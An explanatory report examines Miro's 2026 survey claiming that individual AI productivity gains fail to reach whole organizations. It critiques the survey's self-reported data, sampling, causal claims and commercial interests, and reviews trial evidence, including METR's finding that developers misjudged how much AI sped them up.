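# Miro's 2026 report on why individual AI productivity gains do not reach the whole organization

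## What Miro reported

*The State of Intelligent Collaboration* is a report on AI at work that Miro, a collaboration software company, published on 3 November 2026. Miro surveyed more than 9,500 leaders and workers online. Most said that AI had made them more productive, but far fewer said that it had improved decisions or the way they worked with colleagues. Miro concluded that the gains were not extending beyond the individual. In its English press release, *Individual AI Productivity Soars but Organizational Impact Stalls* (2026), Miro blamed "tool fragmentation and governance gaps" and said that workers were feeling "the strain of single-player AI". Single-player AI is Miro's phrase for AI tools that one person uses alone, outside any space shared with colleagues.

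Miro began in 2011 as an online whiteboard where people in different places could write and draw together in a web browser. Its co-founder and chief executive, Andrey Khusid, described its growth in a McKinsey interview, *How Miro is redefining collaboration across the product development life cycle*. More than 100 million people and 250,000 companies now use it. The whiteboard has become what Miro calls an AI-first canvas, a shared page that both people and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with some independence) can read and write on. *Can Miro’s AI-First Canvas Bridge the Gap*, a note from the technology advisory firm Futurum Group, lists the canvas's main parts as AI assistants called Sidekicks, automated workflows called Flows, a prototyping tool, and connections to programs such as Slack, GitHub and ChatGPT.

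Miro has nearly 4 million paying users and takes in about $600 million a year in subscriptions, nearly 90% of it from business and enterprise customers, according to Bending Spoons (2026), the Milan software group that agreed in September to buy Miro. The sale valued Miro's shares at about $1.79 billion. *Miro CEO* (Constantin, 2026) notes that investors had valued the company at $17.5 billion in January 2022. *Miro deal done* (Dina, 2026) reports that the deal closed on 26 October. The survey came out eight days later.

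### Whom Miro asked

According to the Chinese edition of Miro's press release, *人工智慧大幅提升個人生產力，對企業的影響卻膠滯不前* (2026), the survey ran from September to October 2026. The respondents worked in product development, IT, operations and other functions, across a range of industries in North America, Europe and Asia-Pacific. Miro wanted to know how far their employers had got in adopting AI and what difficulties they faced.

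Miro also asked for their views on "AI workhubs". Gartner, a research firm that advises companies on technology, uses this term for software in which people and AI agents work on shared workflows. Miro counts its own product as one, so it has a commercial interest in the answers. In an earlier study that Miro commissioned from Forrester Consulting, 82% of respondents were interested in AI that supports teamwork, according to Miro's *AI Promises Breakthroughs but Organizations Are Stuck in Implementation Silos*.

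The new survey relies entirely on self-reports. Respondents who said AI had raised productivity were giving personal estimates, and Miro did not measure anyone's work.

### Two kinds of productivity

Miro's conclusion depends on the difference between individual and organizational productivity. Individual productivity is how much work one person completes in a given time. Organizational productivity is how much a whole company produces per worker or per hour, and a common measure is revenue per employee.

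Suppose a sales analyst used to spend a full day on the monthly report and now finishes it by lunch with an AI assistant, doubling the analyst's productivity on that task. The company has 100 employees and takes in $20 million a year, or $200,000 per employee. The free afternoon changes that figure only if it leads to something else, such as the analyst winning more business or the company managing the same business with fewer people. Neither has to happen. The sales director may still read the report on Friday, and a colleague in another office may not know it exists and may build the same one from scratch.

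Pete Bradd, Miro's chief evangelist (a senior spokesperson for its products), gave the duplicated report as an example of a warning sign in an interview two weeks before the survey came out. Gupta reports two other signs in *The 'lone genius' problem*. Handoffs take longer than they used to because the person who receives the work has to reconstruct what the sender did and why, and the gap in how well team members use AI widens, which leaves everyone unsure what they can trust and reuse. Bradd's test for a company is whether AI reduces the total effort of getting from an idea to an outcome, which can't be determined from the time one person saves on one task.

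### The global results

Miro sorts its findings into three groups: gains that have not spread, fragmentation that keeps them from spreading, and strain on workers. Some of the terms need defining. An information silo is information that one team or system holds and others cannot reach. AI governance means a company's rules, permissions and monitoring for its use of AI. Context switching is moving attention between tasks or applications. AI slop is low-quality AI output that someone else has to check or redo.

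| Finding | Who said so | Share |
|---|---|---|
| **Gains that have not spread** | | |
| AI has raised my individual productivity | Workers | 83% |
| AI has made output faster | Respondents | 73% |
| AI has made output better | Respondents | 56% |
| AI has not improved decision-making | Respondents | 52% |
| AI has not improved collaboration between colleagues and teams | Respondents | 60% |
| AI has made decision-making worse | Respondents | Nearly 1 in 10 |
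| **Fragmentation and governance** | | |
| Most AI-assisted work happens in private sessions, outside shared spaces | Respondents | 69% |
| The company struggles with information silos | Enterprises | 49% |
| Visibility of how people use AI is poor or non-existent | Leaders | 40% |
| The lack of unified governance raises compliance and security concerns | Respondents | 58% |
| **Strain on workers** | | |
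| I switch contexts more often than a year ago | Workers | 44% |
| I have more AI-generated output to review | Respondents | 59% |
| I see more AI slop | Respondents | 55% |
| I worry that role boundaries will blur | Respondents | 60% |
| I worry that related roles will merge | Respondents | 47% |
| I worry that the culture of collaboration is declining | Respondents | 44% |
| Work feels lonelier because of increased AI use | Respondents | 1 in 5 |

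In the first group, the share of respondents who credit AI with an improvement falls from 83% for their own productivity to 73% for speed, 56% for quality, at most 48% for decisions and at most 40% for collaboration. The last two figures are upper limits, calculated from the 52% who saw no improvement in decisions and the 60% who saw none in collaboration. The strongest pattern in the survey, and the basis of Miro's headline, is that fewer people report a gain the further an outcome is from their own individual work.

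The figures decline gradually, though, and "stalls" is a strong word for that. Miro writes that "only" 56% saw better quality, but 56% is a majority. Improvements in quality, decisions and collaboration might plausibly carry an individual gain through to the company's results, but they are not organizational productivity in the sense just given. The release gives no global figures from a direct question about those results, such as whether the respondent's company as a whole had become more productive or its revenue had grown.

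The 69% figure is the most important in the second group because it is the evidence that people use AI alone. It describes where AI-assisted work takes place, and a private session can still produce a document that the whole team reads. The 49% figure is given as a share of "enterprises", but people filled in the questionnaire, so it presumably reflects what they said about their employers.

The strain group mixes reported changes with fears. Respondents said they had already noticed more output to review and more slop. The answers about blurred boundaries and merging roles are fears, which people can have even if nothing has changed yet at their company. Miro also reports that 44% of workers said they had to switch contexts more often over the past year. Its wording does not tie that increase to AI, though it does name AI as the cause in the item on loneliness.

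### Australia and New Zealand

Of the 9,500 respondents, 1,031 worked in Australia and New Zealand, and Miro released their results separately. *AI lifts personal productivity, not teamwork, Miro finds* (Laguilles, 2026) reported these results on 18 November. The article does not always label which sample a number describes. Numbers that differ from the global ones almost certainly come from the regional sample. Three numbers are identical to the global ones (83% for individual productivity, 69% for private sessions and 59% for output to review) and could describe either sample.

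Most of the regional answers sit close to the global ones:

| Finding | Global | Australia and New Zealand |
|---|---|---|
| AI has made output faster | 73% | 72% |
| AI has made output better | 56% | 59% |
| Leaders with poor or no visibility of AI use | 40% | 37% |
| Compliance and security concerns | 58% | 63% |
| More AI slop | 55% | 53% |
| Worry that role boundaries will blur | 60% | 65% |
| Worry that the culture of collaboration is declining | 44% | 48% |

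Even in a random sample of about a thousand people, chance alone can move a percentage by three points either way, so few of the differences here need explaining. Respondents in the two countries were perhaps somewhat more worried about compliance and their roles than the sample as a whole. They also reported more harm. More than one in ten said that increased AI use had worsened decision-making, creativity, collaboration and work-life balance, while the global release mentions only decision-making, at just under one in ten.

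The regional results are more valuable for a question that the global release leaves out. One in four respondents said that AI had not improved productivity across their organization, and 23% said that it had not delivered better business outcomes, such as higher revenue, lower costs or more efficient operations. These are the most direct answers Miro has published to its own question, and they fit the headline poorly. A majority in the same region said that AI had not improved decisions or collaboration, yet only a quarter said that it had not improved the organization's productivity. Some of the rest may have chosen "don't know" or a neutral answer, but if organizational impact had stalled, one would expect far more than 25% to report no improvement.

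Bradd read the same results more pessimistically and told Laguilles that the connections that make a team smart "are getting thinner". Bradd cited the 31% of respondents who feel disconnected from colleagues because of increased AI use and the 44% who say AI has made their culture less collaborative. In the global release, 44% is the share who worry about a decline in the culture of collaboration. If both figures come from the same question, respondents' worry about a decline was restated as a decline they had observed.

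### How Miro explains the gap

Most workers are now well past a basic grasp of AI, according to *Die individuelle Produktivität durch KI steigt rasant an* (2026), the German edition of the release from RealtimeBoard, Inc., the company behind Miro. But Miro reports that teams within companies operate separately, their goals do not align, and nobody has settled how to govern AI. Spreading work and the background information it depends on over many applications that do not share data makes this worse. Company culture also tends to favor people who work alone with an AI tool over teams that use one together. Miro argues that these problems keep individual gains from turning into business results at scale.

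Miro also attributes the strain on workers to fragmentation. It argues that AI amplifies unproductive habits when it speeds up a badly organized process, and that this adds to employees' mental load by giving them more drafts to read and more slop to fix. On this view, a company that fixed the fragmentation would both relieve its workers and improve its results.

Dave Ross, who leads Miro's product evangelists, said that customers describe gains for individuals but struggle to scale them across the organization. Ross told Laguilles that faster execution helps, but "decision making and decision quality is the real bottleneck". If Ross is right, a team that drafts proposals twice as fast will mostly end up with more proposals waiting for a decision.

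The survey only partly supports this claim. The finding that 52% saw no improvement in decision-making is consistent with it, but a step can fail to improve without being the bottleneck. To show that decisions are the bottleneck, Miro would have needed to compare how long work waits for a decision with how long it waits for anything else, and none of its released findings covers waiting times.

Ross proposes an AI workhub, a shared place where people and AI make the important decisions together. Ross argues that giving a team and its agents the same background information helps them agree, decide better and then act faster. In Miro's survey, two thirds of enterprise decision-makers said they planned to introduce a workhub within twelve months.

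Bradd told Gupta that vendors typically build AI tools for one user, so every prompt, agent and custom workflow ends up belonging to one person. Colleagues who cannot see what that person has built repeat the work or do it differently, and then spend time reconciling the versions. Bradd draws on MIT research on collective intelligence, which found that a group's performance was more closely related to its members' coordination, their social sensitivity and how evenly they contributed than to their individual IQs. Bradd's own inference is that if smarter members do not by themselves make a smarter group, members with better AI tools may not either.

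Bradd advises teams to pick two or three recurring processes, agree on what AI does in each and what still needs a human decision, and move the AI-assisted steps into a document or canvas that everyone can open. Bradd also advises team members to tell one another which prompt or workflow produced a result.

Khusid, Miro's chief executive, wants a more drastic change than Bradd, whose version needs a shared workspace and some new habits. Speaking in Turin on 7 October, Khusid described companies as long chains in which work passes from one person to the next and each holds a different piece of the context. Khusid said companies should first bring those pieces together. Spreading AI over the existing arrangement will still disappoint, in Khusid's view, and companies should instead design the workflow "from first principles" and only then add people to it. By this reasoning, a company that bought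 a shared workspace but kept its old process would still miss most of the gain. Constantin reports that Miro has tried Khusid's approach in some areas of its own business. It set up parallel teams that did the same work with AI, built a process around them and then extended that process to the rest of the company.

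## What the survey can and cannot show

Miro's survey is weaker evidence than its size suggests, both for the claim that AI's organizational impact has stalled and for the claim that fragmented tools and gaps in governance are the cause.

### The word "stalls"

Miro opens its release by contrasting 83% for individual productivity with 56% for quality. Both figures are opinions about AI's effect on work, and neither describes a company. The two are compatible because an analyst who writes the same report in half the time is more productive even if the report is no better.

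The percentages also show how many people gained, but not how much each gained. If each of the 83% saves one hour in a 40-hour week and the other 17% save nothing, the company frees about 2% of its working time. A manager would struggle to notice 2% among the other things that affect a company's results in a year, such as a price rise or the loss of a large customer. Respondents could therefore report widespread personal gains and no visible company gain even if neither fragmentation nor anything else were blocking those gains.

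Laguilles reported that only about a quarter of respondents in Australia and New Zealand saw no company-wide gain, which counts against the headline. But their answers are poor evidence that companies have gained. A product designer knows how long a mock-up took, but probably has little idea how revenue per employee changed, let alone whether AI was the cause.

"Stalls" also describes a change over time, so showing it takes at least two measurements. Suppose 70% of respondents say AI has improved their company's productivity. The benefit is spreading quickly if 50% said so a year earlier, but it has stalled if 70% already did. A single survey can't show which of these happened.

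Miro's release describes one round of questions and gives no earlier figures for comparison. Miro surveyed workers twice in 2025, but on other themes, so neither survey looks like an earlier round of the 2026 one. Miro's *Energized and excited about AI* (2025) reports how workers felt about the technology, and 46% called their employers "all talk and no action". That summer Miro (2025) surveyed 6,148 full-time knowledge workers for a report on momentum at work. The closest the 2026 survey comes to a trend is the question about context switching, which relies on people's memory of the past year.

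### Sampling error and selection

A survey of 9,500 people sounds precise, and in one narrow sense it is. If Miro had drawn its respondents at random, 95 out of 100 such surveys would land within the margin of error of the true share. The formula for that margin is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the share of people who gave an answer and n is the number of respondents. The margin is widest when p is one half. With 9,500 respondents it is then 1.96 × √(0.25 / 9,500), or 1.0 percentage point. With the 1,031 respondents in Australia and New Zealand it is 3.1 points.

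The formula covers only the error that comes from random sampling. It assumes that every worker had the same chance of being chosen, which is rarely true of online surveys. Many use a panel, a pool of people who have signed up to answer questionnaires, often for a small reward. Miro used an outside firm's panel in the summer of 2025, but in its 2026 release it says only that the survey took place online.

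Suppose 60% of all workers would say AI has made them more productive, and these workers are three times as likely as the rest to answer a survey about AI. The survey would then get 180 responses from them for every 40 from other workers, so 82% of respondents would report a productivity gain. A larger sample wouldn't correct this bias. With a million respondents, the margin of error would shrink to a tenth of a point, but the result would still be 82%.

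Survey firms can correct for traits they know about, such as age or country, by giving some answers more weight. Country matters here because Australia and New Zealand supplied about 11% of Miro's respondents, far more than their share of the workers in the regions it covered. Enthusiasm for AI is much harder to correct for because nobody knows how common it is in the whole workforce.

Selection bias distorts comparisons within the sample less than it distorts the individual percentages. If having too many AI enthusiasts in the sample inflated the 83% who report a personal gain, it probably also inflated the share who credit AI with better collaboration. The gap between the two figures could still be real even if both are too high.

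### Whether fragmentation is the cause

Miro reports that 49% of enterprises struggle with information silos and that 60% of respondents saw no improvement in collaboration. These totals don't show whether the same people gave both answers, so they can't establish a link between silos and the lack of improvement.

If both figures are counts out of the same 100 respondents, all 49 people with silos could be among the 60 who saw no improvement, and silos and poor collaboration would then be closely linked. But it is also possible that only 9 of the 49 saw no improvement, along with all 51 people at companies without silos. Companies with silos would then be doing far better than the rest. That is unlikely, but the totals don't rule it out. To show how silos and collaboration are related, Miro would have to report results separately for respondents with and without silos.

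Even a strong link would not establish the cause. Large companies tend to have both more software and more layers of approval, so size alone could produce silos and slow decisions. Poor results could also come first, because a company that is losing money may put off connecting its systems. And a respondent who is fed up with an employer may answer every question negatively, which would make the answers correlate even if none of the problems caused another.

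A company could test Miro's explanation by randomly choosing some teams to get a shared workspace, making the others wait, and recording how long projects take from proposal to release. If the average fell from 40 days to 30 for teams with the workspace and from 40 to 36 for the waiting teams, the company could attribute six of the ten days saved to the workspace, since the waiting teams saved four without it. The company would have to assign whole teams, because colleagues share tools. Everyone would also need the same AI assistants from the start, or the company couldn't separate the effect of the workspace from the effect of AI.

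Work records can help show whether individual gains reach the whole organization, even without an experiment. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* describes research in which developers with AI tools wrote much more code, but their releases of new software did not increase as much. The researchers could see that the gain shrank because they counted both the code and the releases, whereas Miro asked people for their impressions.

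### Miro's interest in AI workhubs

Two thirds of the enterprise decision-makers in the survey planned to introduce an AI workhub, and Miro hopes they will choose its product. In its blog post *Your legacy productivity tools are dead*, Miro presents AI workhubs as the successor to traditional office software and says it is delighted that Gartner names Miro as an example.

Gartner's definition, as Miro quotes it, is the use of AI "to enhance content creation and automate workplace tasks, decision making and collaboration", making employees more efficient and effective. This is broad enough to cover an ordinary chatbot, and it makes the benefit part of the definition. In Miro's own, narrower description, suites such as Microsoft 365 and Google Workspace continue to handle security, identity and basic data, while the workhub sits on top and routes work through agents and automated workflows.

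A respondent who planned to introduce a workhub could have had either version in mind. The Gartner report that Miro cites dates from February 2026, so some respondents may have first seen the term in the questionnaire. Plans to buy a workhub are evidence of demand, but they are little evidence of whether it will work.

The same goes for a number that Miro uses heavily in its marketing. Gartner (2025) predicted that AI would bring the first real challenge to mainstream productivity tools in 30 years, with a $58 billion market shake-up through 2027. Miro put the figure in the title of its blog post and on *Transform your tech stack for the AI era*, the page where it offers Gartner's workhub report for download. But the figure is a forecast about the software market, and companies can move that much money between suppliers without becoming more productive. Gartner also states that its publications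 are opinions and that it does not endorse any company in them.

Miro offers two customer stories as evidence that workhubs help. Matt Cloke, the chief technology officer of the technology services company Endava, says Miro is speeding up decisions and improving alignment between teams, but Miro gives no figures for either. In the other story, the bag maker FREITAG needed to update its ERP system, the software a company uses to run functions such as finance and stock. A consultancy, Smart System Guild, used Miro's AI workflows and delivered the project in half the time and at half the cost originally estimated.

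The result would be impressive if the estimates were sound, but software estimates are often far off, and a cautious estimate makes any project look fast. Nobody ran the same project without Miro for comparison. Miro also chose which customers to write about, and its blog would not feature a company that the product didn't help.

Miro was using this explanation to market its products months before it ran the survey. At its annual customer event in San Francisco on 19 May 2026, it presented new features as the answer to a gap between individual and company-wide output (TechRound, 2026). CMOtech US quoted Khusid, Miro's chief executive, as saying that "AI leverage is locked inside private chat windows". Four months later, Miro asked workers whether they did their AI-assisted work in private sessions or shared spaces.

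A company with a product to sell may ask mainly about the problems its product addresses, though having a hypothesis before collecting data is not itself a flaw. Miro has a large stake in this hypothesis. Forrester's *Miro’s Big Bet* called the company's strategy coherent but potentially fragile, because a big AI vendor could launch its own shared canvas and wipe out Miro's advantage. It also noted that customers who build their meetings, agents and decisions around one canvas are unlikely to leave it casually. Miro therefore has good reason to win them over soon.

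### The 2025 Forrester study

*The Visual Era Of Collaborative Intelligence* (2025), the earlier study that Miro commissioned from Forrester Consulting, surveyed 518 decision-makers online in August and September 2025. All of them were either bringing AI into at least one departmental workflow or interested in doing so. None ranked below director, and 78% had the final say on buying online software. These are the people Miro sells to, so their answers are much more useful for learning what buyers want than for learning how AI affects ordinary employees.

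Forrester reports that 75% of respondents agreed that most AI tools focus too much on individual productivity. But the poll on the study's web page leaves out "too much" and uses the statement "Most AI tools focus on individual, rather than team, productivity". If respondents saw that version, even someone happy with individual tools could have agreed. A question about what was affecting returns on AI investments comes closer to measuring harm. The most common answer was the use of AI for individuals but not for teamwork, though only 39% chose it.

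The study's most useful figure for Miro's sales team is that 83% of respondents were interested in a canvas-based workspace with AI, which fairly describes Miro's product. Forrester shows results for six of the eleven tools it asked about, and five of the six are canvas-based workspaces or AI built on them. The shares it quotes for these tools all fall between 81% and 83%. When people like every option about equally, it is hard to tell from their answers which they would choose if they had to pay.

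Some of the findings are less convenient for Miro. The three most common difficulties in bringing AI into workflows were a lack of technical skills (37%), the pace of change in AI (36%) and reluctance to change existing workflows (36%). Trouble setting up cross-department workflows because of silos ranked lower, though still in the top five. A shared canvas would not obviously teach people those skills or make them more willing to change their workflows.

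Futurum Group surveyed 820 decision-makers in the first half of 2026 and found another set of obstacles. Unreliable or invented output was the top challenge in adopting generative AI, at 55%, followed by business value, at 43%. These answers don't refute Miro's, because adopting AI is a different problem from spreading its benefits, but they show that people name other problems when a survey lists them. Miro's release has no comparable ranking, so it is unclear whether its respondents would rank fragmentation above weak skills or unreliable AI.

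### Atlassian's "fragmentation tax"

Atlassian, which makes the project-tracking program Jira and the shared-document program Confluence, reached a similar conclusion in *The State of Teams 2026*. In January and February 2026, Atlassian surveyed 12,035 knowledge workers and 173 executives from the Fortune 1000, a list of the largest US companies by revenue. Among the executives, 89% said AI increased speed, but only 6% were sure they had clear examples of an organization-wide return on AI.

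Six percent of 173 is about ten people. Because the question is also about proof, the other 94% would include any executive whose company had gained a lot but who could not trace the gain to AI.

Atlassian's best-known number is the $161 billion a year that it says a "fragmentation tax" costs the Fortune 500. Atlassian calculated it in four steps:

1. Its researchers took the respondents who said that AI was helping their team move faster.
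2. They gave each a score from 0 to 100. The score combined how often the person reported unclear goals, shifting priorities and duplicated work with whether the person said AI was creating more work or problems for the team.
3. They compared the time that high-scoring and low-scoring teams spent on coordination, and found a gap of about 6.4 hours per person per week.
4. They extended that lost time across average Fortune 500 salaries and head counts.

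For a worker who earns $100,000 a year for a 40-hour week, 6.4 hours a week comes to $16,000 a year. The total therefore equals the loss from about ten million such workers.

The third step is the weak point. Teams get a high score for reporting unclear goals and duplicated work, and such teams would spend more time on coordination with or without AI. Without a figure from before AI, or from similar teams that don't use it, the survey cannot show how much of the 6.4 hours AI added. The 6.4 hours is also the difference between teams at opposite ends of a scale, but Sara Gottlieb-Cohen, a researcher at Atlassian, treated it as a typical team's loss when she described teams that AI makes faster as "losing about six hours a person per week to coordination chaos".

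Atlassian says openly that its research guides the design of its products. It also uses the $161 billion figure in advertising. *The Teamwork Dividend*, a marketing paper it produced with Amazon's cloud business, AWS, is subtitled with a promise to solve the $161 billion tax.

### Microsoft's Work Trend Index

Microsoft's survey is larger, and the company explains its method in more detail. For the *2026 Work Trend Index Annual Report* (2026), a research firm questioned 20,000 knowledge workers in ten countries between February and April. The firm excluded anyone who never used generative AI at work, so the results cannot describe the workforce as a whole.

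Microsoft's main finding is that organizational factors account for 67% of AI's reported impact and individual factors for 32%. Its analysts built a statistical model that predicted how much impact each respondent reported from 29 factors. Ten described the workplace, nine described the person's own attitude and habits, and ten were demographic. The analysts measured each factor's importance by shuffling its values among the respondents and recording how much worse the predictions became.

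This procedure measures how useful a factor is for prediction. A worker with a supportive manager may get more out of AI because of the manager, or may be content at work and therefore rate both the manager and the AI highly. Microsoft acknowledges in its method note that the results are "statistical associations, not causal effects" because each person answered all the questions at the same time. Microsoft makes a stronger claim in the main text, where it calls organizational factors the biggest factor behind AI impact.

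Microsoft measured "impact" by combining answers on topics such as creativity, the quality of first drafts, collaboration and career prospects, which are mostly benefits to the individual. The 67% therefore means that people who describe their workplace as supportive also tend to say AI has helped them, not that well-run companies turn AI into more output per employee.

### A shared interest or a shared problem

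Three software companies have now surveyed more than 40,000 people in total and concluded that workers are ahead of their organizations. One possible reason they agree is that they share a commercial interest. A vendor would have little reason to publicize a survey that found no gap, and each company's diagnosis fits what it sells. Miro, which sells a shared workspace, blames work that happens outside shared spaces, while Atlassian blames poor coordination and sells software for coordinating. Microsoft, which already supplies many companies with office software, says they need to redesign work around AI agents, which it also sells.

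The surveys may instead agree because customers of collaboration software companies really do have this problem. These companies often hear about failures of collaboration, and a common complaint attracts companies that want to sell a solution. The surveys would agree under either explanation, so their agreement can't show which is right. Accounts from people who don't sell such software are more helpful.

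*The Organizational AI Gap* (Mollick, 2026) describes the same gap and also uses the phrase "single-player". Executives keep telling Ethan Mollick, who writes about AI at work, that a few teams of two or three people have become ten to a hundred times more productive, while the company around them has not. Mollick puts much of the blame on AI products that pair one person with one AI, which leaves a company of 10,000 people with 10,000 private accounts. This supports both Miro's description of the gap and its explanation for it. But the evidence is stories from companies that adopted AI aggressively, and the gains they describe were made by a few small teams, not by 83% of workers.

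*AI's anti-change agents* (Peck, 2026) also draws on executives, who told Axios that most companies have not worked out what to do after giving their staff AI tools. When BCG (2026) announced the results of its survey of 11,749 workers, it said that AI is reshaping jobs faster than companies are reshaping work. BCG is a consultancy that earns money by helping companies reorganize, so it has its own commercial interest in that message, though unlike Miro it does not sell canvas software.

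The gap between individual and organizational gains is probably real for many companies, since people selling different things, including some who don't sell collaboration software, keep describing it. The evidence that fragmented tools are its main cause is much weaker. Microsoft points to managers and culture, Forrester's respondents pointed first to skills, and Miro's own chief executive also wants companies to redesign their workflows.

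## How much faster AI makes individual workers

AI makes many people faster at particular tasks, sometimes by a quarter or more. The typical saving over a whole week is much smaller, about two hours for someone who uses AI. People are also poor judges of how much AI speeds them up, and Miro's 83% figure is based entirely on their judgements.

### How a trial measures the gain

The time AI saves on a task is the difference between how long a person takes with it and how long the same person would have taken without it, but nobody can observe both. A randomized trial estimates this difference by choosing at random who may use AI. Suppose 200 people write the same press release, and the half randomly given an AI assistant average 18 minutes while the others average 30. Skill and motivation should be about equal in the two groups, so AI is the likely cause of the difference. Comparing people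 who chose to use AI with people who didn't is less reliable, because the two groups may already differ. Jones (2026), in *AI Benefits at Work Unevenly Distributed*, reports for the polling firm Gallup that US employees who use AI are more likely to hold good jobs already.

Researchers report gains either as time saved or as extra output, and the same gain is a larger percentage when measured as output. Cutting a task from 30 minutes to 18 saves 40% of the time but lets a person finish 67% more tasks per hour.

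The measured speedup also depends on when timing stops. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, distinguishes a "stopwatch view", which counts whatever time a clock records, from a "ledger view", which compares two whole workflows up to the point where somebody uses the output. An analyst who sends off an AI draft without checking it looks very fast in the stopwatch view but has saved nothing yet in the ledger view, because a colleague may have to find the mistakes. Most trials time one person on one task, which is closer to the stopwatch view.

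### Early trials

In one of the first trials, Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang (2023) gave 444 college-educated professionals writing tasks from their own occupations and let a random group use ChatGPT. *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, a running review of this research by aleximas, reports that the ChatGPT group finished 0.8 standard deviations faster. If the times followed a bell curve, the average person with ChatGPT was faster than about 79% of the people without it. Evaluators who did not know who had used ChatGPT also rated that group's work 0.4 standard deviations higher.

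Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,172 customer-support agents at a large software firm. The firm introduced an AI assistant gradually, without randomizing who got it first, and the researchers compared agents who had it with those who didn't yet. Agents with the assistant resolved 14% to 15% more issues per hour. The gain was 30% to 35% for less experienced agents and close to zero for the most skilled, whose work quality sometimes fell slightly. The study is a better guide to AI's effect on everyday work than a single writing exercise because the agents were doing their ordinary jobs.

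Programming shows a similar drop between the laboratory and the workplace. Developers in one experiment built a simple web server in 56% less time with GitHub Copilot, an AI tool that suggests code. *From Determinism to Delegation* (2026) compares that result with three field experiments at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company, in which 4,867 developers completed 26% more tasks with AI. If the hours stayed the same, that is about 21% less time per task. Even this may overstate the gain, since a developer can raise the number of completed tasks by splitting the same work into smaller tasks.

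The gain also depends on whether the task suits the tool. In an experiment with 758 consultants at BCG, those with GPT-4 worked 25% faster and produced better results on tasks the model could handle. On a task beyond the model's abilities, they did 19 percentage points worse than colleagues without AI, apparently because they trusted confident wrong answers, as aleximas recounts.

### Trials from 2025 and 2026

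Later trials have not consistently found a larger gain. In one by Harang Ju and Sinan Aral, 2,310 people made advertisements with a human or AI partner. Those with an AI partner produced about 73% more ad copy per worker, but pairs of humans made better images.

*Does AI Save Time on Product Design?* (2026) studied workers more like Miro's respondents, many of whom work in product development. Product managers and designers were randomly assigned to edit the design of a social media app with or without an AI tool that works from written prompts. The tool saved managers time on the simpler edits, but it saved designers time only on the most complex one. A trained designer can probably make a simple change by hand in about the time it takes to describe it.

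All of these people used AI to complete text or answer prompts. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) notes that the productivity studies it reviewed tested only such first-generation tools. An agent that reads a whole codebase and makes the changes itself could have a quite different effect, and the few studies of agents so far have had mixed results.

*Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (2026) describes two days on which developers at a company tried an agent on robotics tasks. The agent did not help them complete more tasks, finish sooner or build anything that worked better. The researchers were surprised that it did worst on the tasks most like those in their earlier tests, where a language model had managed the key steps. They attributed much of the result to the developers' inexperience with agents, and the gap in code quality narrowed between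 the first day and the second.

Programmers in *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) got their first task right more often with an AI agent, but understood the resulting code less well. After the researchers adjusted for first-task performance, agent users were worse at extending the code on their own. Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin found something similar in a study of 52 engineers learning a new programming library. Those with an AI assistant finished about two minutes faster, a difference that could have been due to chance, and scored 50% on a later quiz, compared with 67% for those without it. Timing only the first task would not capture this loss of understanding, which affects whoever has to change the code next.

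### Feeling faster and being faster

The best-known evidence that people misjudge AI's effect comes from METR, a research organization that tests AI systems. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), METR recruited 16 developers and paid them $150 an hour. They maintained large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and improve, and had worked on them for five years on average.

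Each developer listed real jobs that the project needed, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI on each job. When AI was allowed, most used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The developers completed 246 jobs, which took about two hours each, and recorded their screens. METR counted the time to write the first version and the time to make corrections after a colleague's review.

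The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. After the study they believed it had cut it by 20%. In fact, jobs took 19% longer when AI was allowed. Outside experts made an even larger error. For a job that would take 100 minutes without AI, the estimates and the result come to:

| Estimate or result | Time with AI allowed |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 61 minutes |
| Machine learning experts' forecast | 62 minutes |
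| Developers' forecast | 76 minutes |
| Developers' belief afterwards | 80 minutes |
| Measured | 119 minutes |

The measured figure comes from times the developers logged for each job, so their overall impression did not match the times they had recorded. They predicted fairly well which jobs would take longer than others, but misjudged the difference AI would make.

In the screen recordings, developers using AI spent less of their time writing code and searching for information, and more of it writing prompts, waiting for output and checking it, which may explain where the extra time went. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Becker and colleagues also found that AI slowed developers more on the parts of a project they knew best, and that the developers thought the AI lacked the unwritten knowledge they had built up over years.

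Sixteen people on mature projects, some with more than a million lines of code, are not a typical workforce. The authors say that AI could well speed up work on small new projects or in unfamiliar code. But people also misjudged the speed-up in a very different setting. Participants in *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) did simple mental tasks that took about a minute and a half. They expected AI to save 55.7 seconds, but it saved 7.5. They estimated their unaided time almost correctly but thought they would need only 43 seconds with AI, when they needed 86. Using AI for a task made people more inclined to believe in the speed-up.

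One likely reason people overestimate how much time AI saves is that they mistake less effort for less time, as *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (2026) proposes. In the experiment on simple tasks, participants reported less effort with AI, though the reduction was smaller than they expected. Reading a draft may be easier than writing one but take just as long. If this is right, some of Miro's 83% may be mistaking a real reduction in effort for a saving in time.

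### What newer models change

Starting in August 2025, METR tried to repeat its trial with newer tools. The new trial covered more than 800 tasks and 57 developers, ten of them from the original group. METR (2026) estimates that the returning developers took 18% less time per task with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the new recruits, the estimate was 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both estimates suggest a speed-up, but both intervals include a small slowdown.

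The true gain was probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those who did told METR that they had not submitted some jobs because they didn't want to do them without AI. Suppose AI would halve the time a developer needs for five of ten jobs and make no difference to the other five. If the developer submits only the other five, the trial will show no effect. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged more people from taking part. Developers who ran several agents at once, or did other work while an agent was busy, found it hard to say how long each job had taken.

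METR thinks developers were probably faster with AI by early 2026 than a year earlier, but it calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the increase. In a progress report, METR (2026) says more firmly that newer models bring "material acceleration". The 19% slowdown is therefore a poor guide to how AI affects developers now. It is still good evidence that people can misjudge the effect by some 40 percentage points, and METR has not shown that this error has shrunk.

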